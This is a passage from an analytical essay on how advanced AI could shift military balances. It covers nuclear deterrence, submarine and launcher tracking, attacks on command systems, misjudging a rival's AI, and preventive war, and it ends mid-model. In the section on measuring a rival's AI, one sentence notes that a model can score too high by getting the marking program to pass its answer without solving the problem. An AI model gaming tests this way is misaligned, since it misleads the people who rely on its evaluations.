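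Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same. They picture an invasion along a front with ten points where the attacker might break through. Only a limited force, counted as one unit, can fight usefully at any one point. The attacker loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

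| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 units |
| 3 units | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 units |
| 5 units | 0.5 | 5 | None |

The two armies are equal in every row. As both grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more gaps in the defender's thin line. Eventually the defender has enough troops to close the gaps.

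The same pattern appears in a model of undiscovered software flaws. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds D, the attacker will on average have A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, it has none. Better AI tools for finding flaws could therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later.

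The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. That matters in cases like the December discovery, because replacing cryptography takes much longer than learning that it is weak. In the defenders' favour, similar AI tools might find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only an attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may hold for attacks by drone swarms but probably not for missile defence.

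Fearon is more definite about land war, though he calls his view a guess. AI would improve firepower and targeting for both sides, but he expects defenders to gain more because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. More sophisticated mines that defenders can control would add to their advantage. He also expects cyberattacks to make every complex operation less dependable. Starting a war becomes riskier if a general cannot tell whether an enemy has broken into the army's systems. However, a state that can clear intruders from its own systems while disabling its enemy's could gain a large advantage in the short run.

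The stalled Russian advances fit Fearon's guess. But he also credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that it had disputed with Armenia for decades. Drones favoured the attacker there because Azerbaijan had adopted them much better than Armenia had. His point about crossing ground also has little bearing on war at sea, where ships on both sides are exposed. A shift towards defence would not always make states safer, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, since deterring attacks then requires heavy spending and the wars that still occur are large. States could therefore become worse off as a strong offensive advantage shrank to a moderate one, and better off only if it shrank further.

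### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

None of the cases so far has given one major power control over another. Some writers nevertheless expect AI to give one state a decisive strategic advantage over all others. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. A small lead in AI therefore grows.
3. The leader turns its lead into weapons before its rivals can answer.
4. Those weapons can defeat nuclear retaliation.

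The fourth premise depends on the technical details of submarines, missiles and command systems. If it fails, the leader could not safely impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival. The first three premises can also fail on their own.

The first premise has good support, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But the second premise requires more than a one-time speed-up. If AI doubles the pace of research and then adds nothing further, a lead gains value once and then stops growing. The gap keeps widening only if each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner.

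As an invented example, suppose that capability first takes six months to double and that a rival is six months behind. After six months, the leader is twice as capable as its rival. If each doubling then takes 20% less time than the last, the leader is 5.7 times as capable after 22 months and 11 times after 25, although the rival is still only six months behind. If every doubling takes six months, the leader remains twice as capable. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, perhaps because experiments need more computing power than anyone can supply, the leader is only 1.6 times as capable after 22 months. The second premise therefore depends on whether better AI speeds up progress more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

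Espionage could close the gap even if AI progress feeds on itself. The Soviet Union based its first atomic bomb on an American design that its spies had obtained. A trained AI model is a file, so it is easier to steal than the factories needed to make a bomb. Chinese hackers have already entered American communications networks, water systems and power grids, in campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. But a thief also needs the chips to run a stolen model on a large scale. American experts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer estimate that China is six months or less behind in the best models but probably years behind in making advanced chips. A stolen model also goes out of date quickly when progress is fast, so the thief would have to keep stealing.

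Companies make it easier for rivals to copy them without theft when they sell their models and publish their methods. Pruet and colleagues observe that only a few countries produce the most advanced models but that many groups are not far behind. A leader could make copying harder by keeping its best models secret and using them only for its own research. Rivals would then have to make the same discoveries themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did with the weaknesses in cryptography. Copying and independent discovery make it uncertain that a lead will grow, but it still could, particularly if the leader also has far more chips.

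Production delays count against the third premise, but they slow down both sides. Suppose that a leader begins work on a weapon six months before its rival begins work on an answer, and each needs five years to produce and adopt its design. The leader then has the weapon to itself for only six months. If AI helps the leader finish in two years while the rival still needs five, the leader has it to itself for three and a half years. If political quarrels stretch the leader's work to seven years, the rival is ready first. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how much faster it can turn designs into working forces, and a lead in AI research does not guarantee that speed.

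The leader also has to make enough weapons and learn to use them. Britain sent the first tanks into battle on the Somme in September 1916, but had only 49 available and many broke down, so the Germans saw the new weapon before it could decide the war. American experience with AI suggests similar delays. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 but did not order that it become a permanent budget programme until March 2026, according to CSIS. Government auditors found in 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its wider effort to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Advanced AI might shorten such delays by designing automated factories or training soldiers, but the same institutions would have to adopt those changes first.

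The third premise is more plausible for weapons that need little production. Cyberattacks are the obvious example, although a rival can often repair its systems and may find the same flaws. Better planning is another example. Pruet and colleagues point out that some moves look attractive until their consequences appear several decisions later. If a trap closes after eight moves, a state whose AI can reliably look ten moves ahead could set it for a rival who can see only six. A small difference in capability would then have a sudden effect. But war is less predictable than a board game. As Fearon notes, even a superintelligent opponent cannot predict a general's route of attack if the general chooses it by tossing a coin in private.

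The argument that AI could give a state a decisive advantage does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Its first premise is about how fast AI progresses once AI can do much of the research. The second requires a lead and a pace that keeps rising, and the third requires the lead to outlast a rival's efforts to copy or counter it. The fourth depends on a very high level of capability. A rival who believes all four premises may act as though the advantage were real, even if it is not.

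## Whether AI could undo nuclear retaliation

A lead in AI cannot give one state control over all others if its rivals can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. North Korea shows how much this ability protects a weak state. James Fearon points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the country has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Today the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but still cannot safely invade it, as long as some North Korean weapons would survive an American attack.

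The survival of a country's nuclear weapons matters more than its total strength, because it can use them to destroy a city without first defeating the enemy's army. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which a bigger and more skilful wrestler can beat an opponent who cares more about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un would probably run a greater risk to stay in power than any American president would run to remove him, and an AI boom that made the American economy ten times larger would not change that. Such confrontations are still dangerous, because both sides may accept a high risk of nuclear war over a place that matters greatly to each, such as Taiwan.

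AI would undermine nuclear deterrence only if it let an attacker escape retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways this could happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The attacker could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, disable the network that carries the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

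### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine is very quiet compared with the background noise of the sea. Nuclear submarines have collided because they could not detect each other.

The strongest argument that AI could find submarines is that it could combine several weak signals. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement can leave a faint wake on the surface that satellite radar sometimes picks up. AI could compare these traces with sonar data from thousands of sensors and notice patterns that people would miss. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, says that satellites scanning the sea with lasers can also detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in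 clear weather. Satellites would reveal a submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could alert the searching forces when a submarine passed.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the open Atlantic. But it was never good enough to destroy the whole Soviet deterrent in a single strike.

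A defender today has many possible ways to protect its submarines, such as jamming sensors, sabotaging those near its coast or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The drones that hunt submarines have little endurance and can't communicate far without risking detection. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home and protect them with their own sensors. Fearon relays a cruder suggestion from Andrew Lim, that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could hunt them. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. A sharp acceleration in research could make that forecast wrong.

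Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some of Russia's and China's missiles, are easier to find because satellites and drones can watch roads. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training AI systems. Bracken writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, already makes it possible to track and destroy submarines and many missiles. He gives the example of car insurers, whose phone apps can distinguish a teenager's driving from a parent's. But drivers install those apps to get a discount, whereas a missile crew has good reason to leave its phones behind.

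An attacker must also hit the launcher before it moves away. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in half an hour, roughly the flight time of a long-range missile, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine might arrive in ten minutes, which shrinks the circle to about 140 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed makes either circle four times as large, so driving faster is a useful countermeasure. The defender can also hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and move the real ones at random times under cloud or at night. None of these measures requires good AI. An attacker could try to correct its aim continuously, but Horowitz thinks such a plan relies heavily on uncertain technologies.

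### The limits of combining data

Military leaders have predicted before that they would be able to find every target. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, said that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That period has ended, but Iran could still strike American forces in November 2026, nine months into a war in which those forces had used AI to help find targets.

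Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that such predictions fail for reasons that faster computers will not remove. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains two of these reasons. First, some data are false because sensors break and enemies plant lies, and deciding which reports to ignore requires a theory that does not come from those reports. Second, the work of fitting all the reports into one consistent picture can grow much faster than the number of reports.

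If a commander has 20 sightings and each could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations (2^20). With 100 sightings, there are about 10^30. A computer cannot avoid this problem by judging each sighting separately, which would take only 100 judgements, because accepting one report changes the odds on the rest. For example, a launcher seen at one bridge cannot be the launcher seen 50 kilometres away five minutes later.

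Lin also explains how an attacker might get round this obstacle. The theoretical results describe the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. Computers can also find approximate answers with far less computation. Approximate answers are good enough for many military purposes, but in a disarming strike, an attacker who is right about 38 of 40 launchers leaves two able to fire. Geist suggests that the problem may be beyond even extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure of that, but agrees that it is very hard.

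AI can also help the side that is hiding its forces. Lin notes that a defender can test its decoys in simulated attacks on its own forces, which it knows better than any attacker. A review in Insight Turkey describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine fake images, false signals and radar deception to exploit an enemy's blind spots. West Point's Modern War Institute imagines underwater drones that adjust their signatures to mimic a missile submarine. If ten submarines sailed among ninety perfect imitations, an attacker would have to track all hundred vessels to be sure of destroying the ten.

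Horowitz raises the possibility of uncrewed submarines or bombers that carry nuclear weapons and stay out for months. They could make a small arsenal harder to destroy because they would rarely return to base, although nobody would be on board to prevent an accident. AI could therefore make nuclear forces more likely to survive an attack than they are now, especially if the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's.

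### Disabling command and control

A missile that survives an attack is useless if nobody can order its launch. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American nuclear command network, including satellites that watch for the heat of missile launches, radars, command posts and communications links. AI could help an attacker find flaws in these systems' software. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten the network, and the hardest to assess. Even a temporary disruption could help the attacker, who could use an hour's delay in the defender's response to destroy more launchers. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to gain outright control of a rival's warning system, but could use AI to help confuse or delay it, or to make its operators doubt what they see.

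Fearon proposes isolating nuclear systems from outside networks much more rigorously. Some links have to use radio, and he suggests protecting these with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026, which makes encryption alone less reassuring. If each printed code is used only once, the codes do not rely on a mathematical problem that AI might solve, though an enemy could still steal them or bribe the people who hold them.

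A cyberattack on communications would also leave the missiles intact. The defender could restore contact and fire them unless the attacker soon destroyed them by other means. States have prepared for a complete loss of contact. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. By most accounts, the Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer.

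The attacker would have trouble rehearsing. A trial hack of the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, so the attacker would have to practise on a model, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

### Near-perfect missile defence

The third way to escape retaliation is a shield good enough to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive in under 30 minutes. They may be accompanied by decoys that look like warheads to radar. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's.

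Missiles have been cheaper to fire than to stop. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. AI could help the defender distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors, but Pimpale considers cheaper production more important. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI will make it possible to develop and build military hardware for about a tenth of today's cost. A state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

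Pimpale's evidence comes from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of their spending and administration for another 21% to 22%, and most of this is desk work. Even if AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the companies would still spend 31% to 51% of the original total. Cutting costs tenfold would therefore also require much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, as a sensor that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

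Making interceptors ten times cheaper would only bring their price down to $1 million each, the same as the missiles they have to stop. In Pimpale's example of a successful shield, interceptors cost $100,000 each, a hundredfold saving. Cheap decoys would make the missiles even harder to stop.

A state facing such a shield could also go around it. Hypersonic missiles can change direction in flight, and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit can arrive from unexpected directions. Fearon asks why a country that cannot keep out smuggled drugs should expect to keep out small nuclear devices. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack a coast from underwater. Fearon attributes this partly to Russian concern about American missile defence and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recounts that the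 superpowers agreed to that treaty in 1972 because they recognised that missile defences could upset the balance that deterred both from striking first.

### How certain an attacker would need to be

Suppose a state hides 40 launchers with one missile each, and a rival attacks all of them at once. If the rival has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

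| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 40 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 2 |
| 99% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 99.975% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker who wants to be 99% sure of complete success can therefore miss only about once in every 4,000 attempts. Missile defence makes the task easier. If the attacker destroys each launcher with 95% probability and then shoots down nine in ten of the surviving missiles, the chance that none gets through rises from 13% to 82%. This is the best reason to worry about attackers combining methods, although there is still almost one chance in five that at least one missile gets through.

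In practice, failures are seldom independent. All 40 attacks might rely on the same satellites, the same software and the same assumptions about how the defender hides its launchers. If these shared systems work perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise fail completely, each launcher still faces a 95% chance of destruction, and an average of two still survive. But the attacker destroys all 40 in 95% of cases, instead of the 13% expected if failures were independent, and none in the other 5%. Correlation can therefore make complete success much more likely, but it can also make failure much worse. It also limits how confident an attacker can be. If there is a 5% chance that a new kind of camouflage will hide the launchers from the software, no improvement in the missiles can raise the chance of success above 95%.

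The attacker would also have to know these odds before it struck. To be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than one launcher in 4,000, it would need about 12,000 consecutive realistic trials without a miss. Even these trials would not reveal a mistake in its theory of how the enemy hides, because they would be based on that theory. And nobody can fully test an attack on an enemy's submarines, launchers, silos and communications all at once. Fearon therefore doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

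How certain of success a state must be before it attacks depends partly on politics. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear strategists. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the United States. The US government has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who held that view and thought war inevitable might attack 40 launchers expecting two to survive. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he estimates could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one moral barrier to an attack. Still, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years after 1945, when it was the only nuclear power.

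### Partial gains and slow rebuilding

AI could set off an arms race by making nuclear forces easier to destroy, even if the odds of destroying all of them remain low. Suppose that better tracking raises an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 50% to 90%. If the defender has 40 launchers, the average number that survive falls from 20 to 4. To get back to 20, the defender would need 200 launchers. Its rival might then feel less safe and build more weapons of its own. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that surveillance of submarines, bombers and mobile launchers could start such a race.

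A frightened state might also take quicker and cheaper steps. It could put its forces on higher alert and prepare to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. It could also let lower-ranking commanders launch without a new order from the top. Horowitz argues that states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are less confident that they can retaliate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how fear of losing command and control can lead a state to automate retaliation. According to the Modern War Institute, North Korea announced in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangered its nuclear command system.

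These steps make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but they increase the risk of a launch by mistake. Even driving launchers faster makes accidents more likely, as Winter-Levy notes. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore secure retaliation could be dangerous as well as expensive. So even if he is right that states can keep their deterrents, the world could still become more dangerous.

Much then depends on how long a state needs to repair a weakness. The first Columbia-class submarine is due to take eleven years to build. If a rival took four years to learn how to find the older submarines, and the defender, starting at the same time, took eleven to replace them, the older submarines would be exposed for seven years. Decoys and new patrol routes could shorten or eliminate that period.

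Generous and colleagues are not sure that any change to existing forces would protect against weaknesses that AI might find. They favour preparing many different ways of delivering nuclear weapons, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. They acknowledge that this could lead to a destabilising arms race.

An attacker would need years to build a missile shield or fill the ocean with sensors, and its rivals could watch the work and respond. Analysing the data it already collects more effectively would require much less construction, and rivals might not notice. Mobile launchers may therefore be more exposed to a sudden, secret breakthrough than submarines, since finding submarines would probably require many new sensors.

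An actual disarming strike would require very advanced AI and a lead large enough that the defender could not use similar tools to hide its weapons. The attacker would have to act faster than the defender could adequately respond, and its leaders would have to believe an estimate they could not fully test. Larger arsenals and higher alert levels could come about much more easily, since they require only moderately better tracking or a government's belief, even a mistaken one, that better tracking is coming. Neither side would need a lead, because two equal rivals could each become better at finding the other's weapons.

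## What leaders believe about a rival's AI

No government can freely inspect a rival's AI, so each acts on an estimate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that deterrence depends less on the actual speed of progress towards AGI, or on AGI's actual effects, than on what decision-makers believe and expect about both. The editors describe this as a distinction between strategic reality and strategic perception.

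A state can react as strongly to a false alarm as to a true one, because it cannot tell them apart. Waiting may bring a mistake to light, but leaders who think they are losing their chance to act will find it hard to wait.

Mueller points out that leaders who fear a rival's AI will start a war only if they also decide that using force is a good idea, given what they would likely lose. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the losses would be so obvious. He thinks attacks are harder to deter when they look small, deniable or unlikely to bring heavy losses.

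Leaders' expectations about what AI will do matter, as does their view of who is ahead. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that could make a preventive attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI quotes a RAND paper on the same subject, which finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

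Exercises at RAND give some support to this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants recommended ways for the US government to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, people who already favour aggressive policies may be more inclined to believe in such an advantage, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of what they recommend.

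### Why a rival's AI is hard to measure

Once the superpowers had satellites, each could count many of the other's missiles. Sarah Kreps observes that AI has no such visible indicators, because progress lies in data, private code and privately owned computers. Computing power is the nearest equivalent. Miles Brundage notes that few companies make advanced chips and that large data centres use a lot of electricity, so governments can already make informed estimates of a rival's computing power.

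These estimates leave out a lot. A country may run a data centre on another country's territory, and it may use the chips to train a new model or only to answer customers' questions. Its algorithms may also be better than its rival's. If they are four times as efficient, 100,000 of its chips can do as much as 400,000 of the rival's, and this difference isn't visible from above.

Tests of finished models can mislead as well. A model may score too high because its training data included the test questions, or because it got the marking program to pass its answer without solving the problem. It may score too low because the testers did not give it the right tools. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI as imprecise and frequently wrong. Even METR, which works with the models themselves, can measure their capabilities only roughly.

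A foreign government may not be able to test the most important models. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models, and testing every public American model the day before the announcement would not have shown a government that these models existed. The joint statement gives few details, so a foreign government could now conclude either that the companies are hiding something much more powerful or that they are exaggerating.

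Espionage could fill some of the gaps in what leaders know. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow technical developments inside American AI projects, because the United States probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. But he thinks predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder. Spies might learn from a stolen file how well a model writes software, but not whether it could help find a submarine.

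*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that threatened to sabotage a rival's project would face the same problem. This is a good argument against attacking, but it may not restrain every leader. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly on the basis of faulty intelligence about its weapons.

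### The missile gap

A well-known false belief about a rival's technology dates from the late 1950s. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs had cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers. Even that was too high, and the United States was well ahead.

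An impressive new AI model could have the same effect as Sputnik, a spectacular public success that suggested a military force the Soviet Union did not yet have in any quantity. Khrushchev benefited from the exaggeration, as did Americans who wanted to spend more on missiles. Mueller sees a similar incentive today for companies that want investment to talk up AGI. He advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, but concedes that the US government has little influence over this compared with the companies.

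A false belief about a rival's AI might last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Photographs that showed few launch sites were strong evidence that there were few missiles, but no photograph of a data centre can show that the models inside are weak. The missile gap was also an overestimate, whereas a government that judges a rival's AI by its public models could just as easily underestimate it.

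Belief in a missile gap led to an arms build-up, though not directly to a war. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although its analysts had stopped believing in the gap before the first one entered service. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described America's nuclear superiority, which reassured Americans but exposed Soviet weakness. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, which many historians think was partly an attempt to narrow the American lead.

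### How both sides can expect to win

Uncertainty about strength can lead to war even if leaders on both sides are rational. James Fearon explained how in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may fail because each has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. (Fearon also described commitment problems, which can cause war even when both sides know all the facts.)

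Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think A has a 50% chance of winning, A expects a war to be worth 40 (half of 100, minus 10) and will accept any larger share. B also expects 40 from a war, so it will let A have up to 60. Any share for A between 40 and 60 would avoid a war. But suppose each side has made secret advances in AI, so that A puts its chance of winning at 70% and B puts its own at 60%. A now wants at least 60, and B will give up no more than 50.

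| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Cost of war to each | Least A will accept | Most B will give A | Settlement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| 70% | 60% | 10 | 60 | 50 | No |
| 70% | 60% | 60 | 10 | 100 | Yes |

A and B could try to settle the matter by comparing their forces, but AI makes this difficult. If A has found a flaw in B's air defence software, proving it would let B repair the flaw. If A announces the flaw without proof, B has reason to doubt it, because A could gain from the claim even if it had found nothing. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack might already have compromised one side's forces, so that side would enter a confrontation with a false idea of its own strength.

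The last row of the table shows why nuclear weapons make such mistakes less dangerous. When a war would do each side damage worth 60, a settlement is possible however much they disagree about who would win. The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed what most disputes are worth. Overconfidence in AI is therefore most dangerous when leaders also think they can keep a war limited, or that AI will protect them from retaliation.

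### Whether speed or secrecy is the greater danger

Kreps favours quick progress because it would shorten the period in which leaders have to guess. She warns against a long period of guessing by pointing to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training, even if the code stays secret. Hardware audits and records of energy use could help confirm both. She also hopes that AGI would make relations more stable by helping leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would hurt their own economies.

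History only partly supports Kreps. Satellites had largely settled the question of the missile gap a year before the Cuban crisis, but better knowledge of the numbers did not prevent it. States can also misread what they see. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Mueller attributes major wars largely to clever leaders who decided badly despite having reasonably good information. More information can even make a race worse. Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to a rival that does not.

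Brundage sees speed itself as the danger. He argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers had spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and building contacts between their armed forces. They set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed how badly they needed one. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, he argues, leaving no time for such steps before a frightened state felt it had to strike first. He also wants states to verify one another's conduct, so he and Kreps disagree more about pace than about openness.

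A country can underestimate a rival's AI if the rival makes a rapid advance in secret. Suppose that AI capability is doubling every 3.6 months in two rival countries, and one of them secretly finds a method that halves the doubling time to 1.8 months. After six months, its AI is about ten times as capable as before, but the other country, going by the old trend, expects it to be only 3.2 times as capable. If the improvement comes from a better algorithm, the number of chips and the electricity bill may not change.

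Progress here is fast but lacks the openness that Kreps requires, so her argument gives no reason to expect stability. Brundage's account only partly fits, because a rival that has noticed nothing has no new reason to attack. The danger is probably greatest if part of the secret leaks. The rival might learn that progress has accelerated, but not by how much or for what purpose. It would then have both the uncertainty that Kreps fears and the urgency that Brundage describes.

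Delaney's analysis suggests that an attack may be most likely if AI improves at a moderate pace. If AI improves slowly, there might be no country that gains a decisive lead. If it leaps ahead, a rival may find out too late to respond, though Delaney would be surprised by such a leap after years of fairly steady progress. An acceleration lasting months or years could be fast enough to threaten a rival and slow enough for the rival to notice and respond. Faster progress could therefore make an attack more or less likely, depending on how fast AI was already improving.

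Openness, Kreps's remedy, would reduce the danger in the hard case if the rival had overestimated the advance, but not if the rival was right that it was about to lose its deterrent. Brundage's concern about speed would still apply in that situation.

### Leaders who doubt superintelligence

Officials who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to fight over it, and many in China seem to have other priorities. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI and are not aiming for AGI. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use.

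Leaders may also accept that AGI is coming but doubt that being first matters much. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily, because enemies adapt and wars between great powers are extremely hard to win decisively. Leaders who agree have less reason to rush AGI development or keep it secret.

Such doubts may not last. Delaney puts the chance at about 70% that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, because he expects Chinese awareness of AI to grow as its effects become clearer. He also warns that if the scepticism continues, a breakthrough could take Beijing by surprise. Leaders who had dismissed superintelligence for years might then have to judge the breakthrough within days, with no experience of weighing the evidence.

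Import AI points out that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI might become may encourage the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely, but if they say little, leaders will be unprepared. Scepticism offers a government limited protection if its rival is convinced. Chinese officials who think AGI is a fantasy would still have to prepare for what Washington might do to get it first.

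## Power shifts and preventive war

Two states can go to war over AI even if neither is mistaken about the other. Suppose both know that state A will be far stronger than state B in two years. A wants no war before then, so it promises never to use its future strength against B. B has little reason to believe this, because nobody will be able to hold A to its promise by then. B may therefore fight now, while it still has a fair chance, even if A's present leaders mean what they say. A's inability to make a believable promise about its future conduct is a commitment problem, which Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* treats as a separate cause of war from the private information that lets both sides expect to win.

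Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why concessions from A to B may not prevent war. To keep the peace, A has to give B at least as much as B could get by fighting today. If that is more than A can concede at once, A has to promise the rest for later, when A will be strong enough to withhold it. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, A is certain to want to withhold it. B expects this, so it fights before A grows stronger.

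Fearon described three kinds of commitment problem, which Powell argues are closely related. One leads to preventive war. Another leads to pre-emptive attacks when striking first gives an advantage. The third concerns disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as a mountain pass. Advanced AI could create the third kind of problem as well as the first, since a state that gave up some of its chips to keep the peace would be weaker in the next dispute.

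### A simple model

The argument can be put in numbers. In each round, two states divide a prize worth 1, such as control of a disputed region. Either can go to war instead, and the winner then takes the whole prize in every round from then on. Four quantities matter:

- p is the rising state's chance of winning a war fought now.
- p′ is its chance of winning a war fought in the next round.
- c is what a war costs the declining state, spread over all later rounds. If c is 0.1, the war does as much harm as losing a tenth of the prize in every round.
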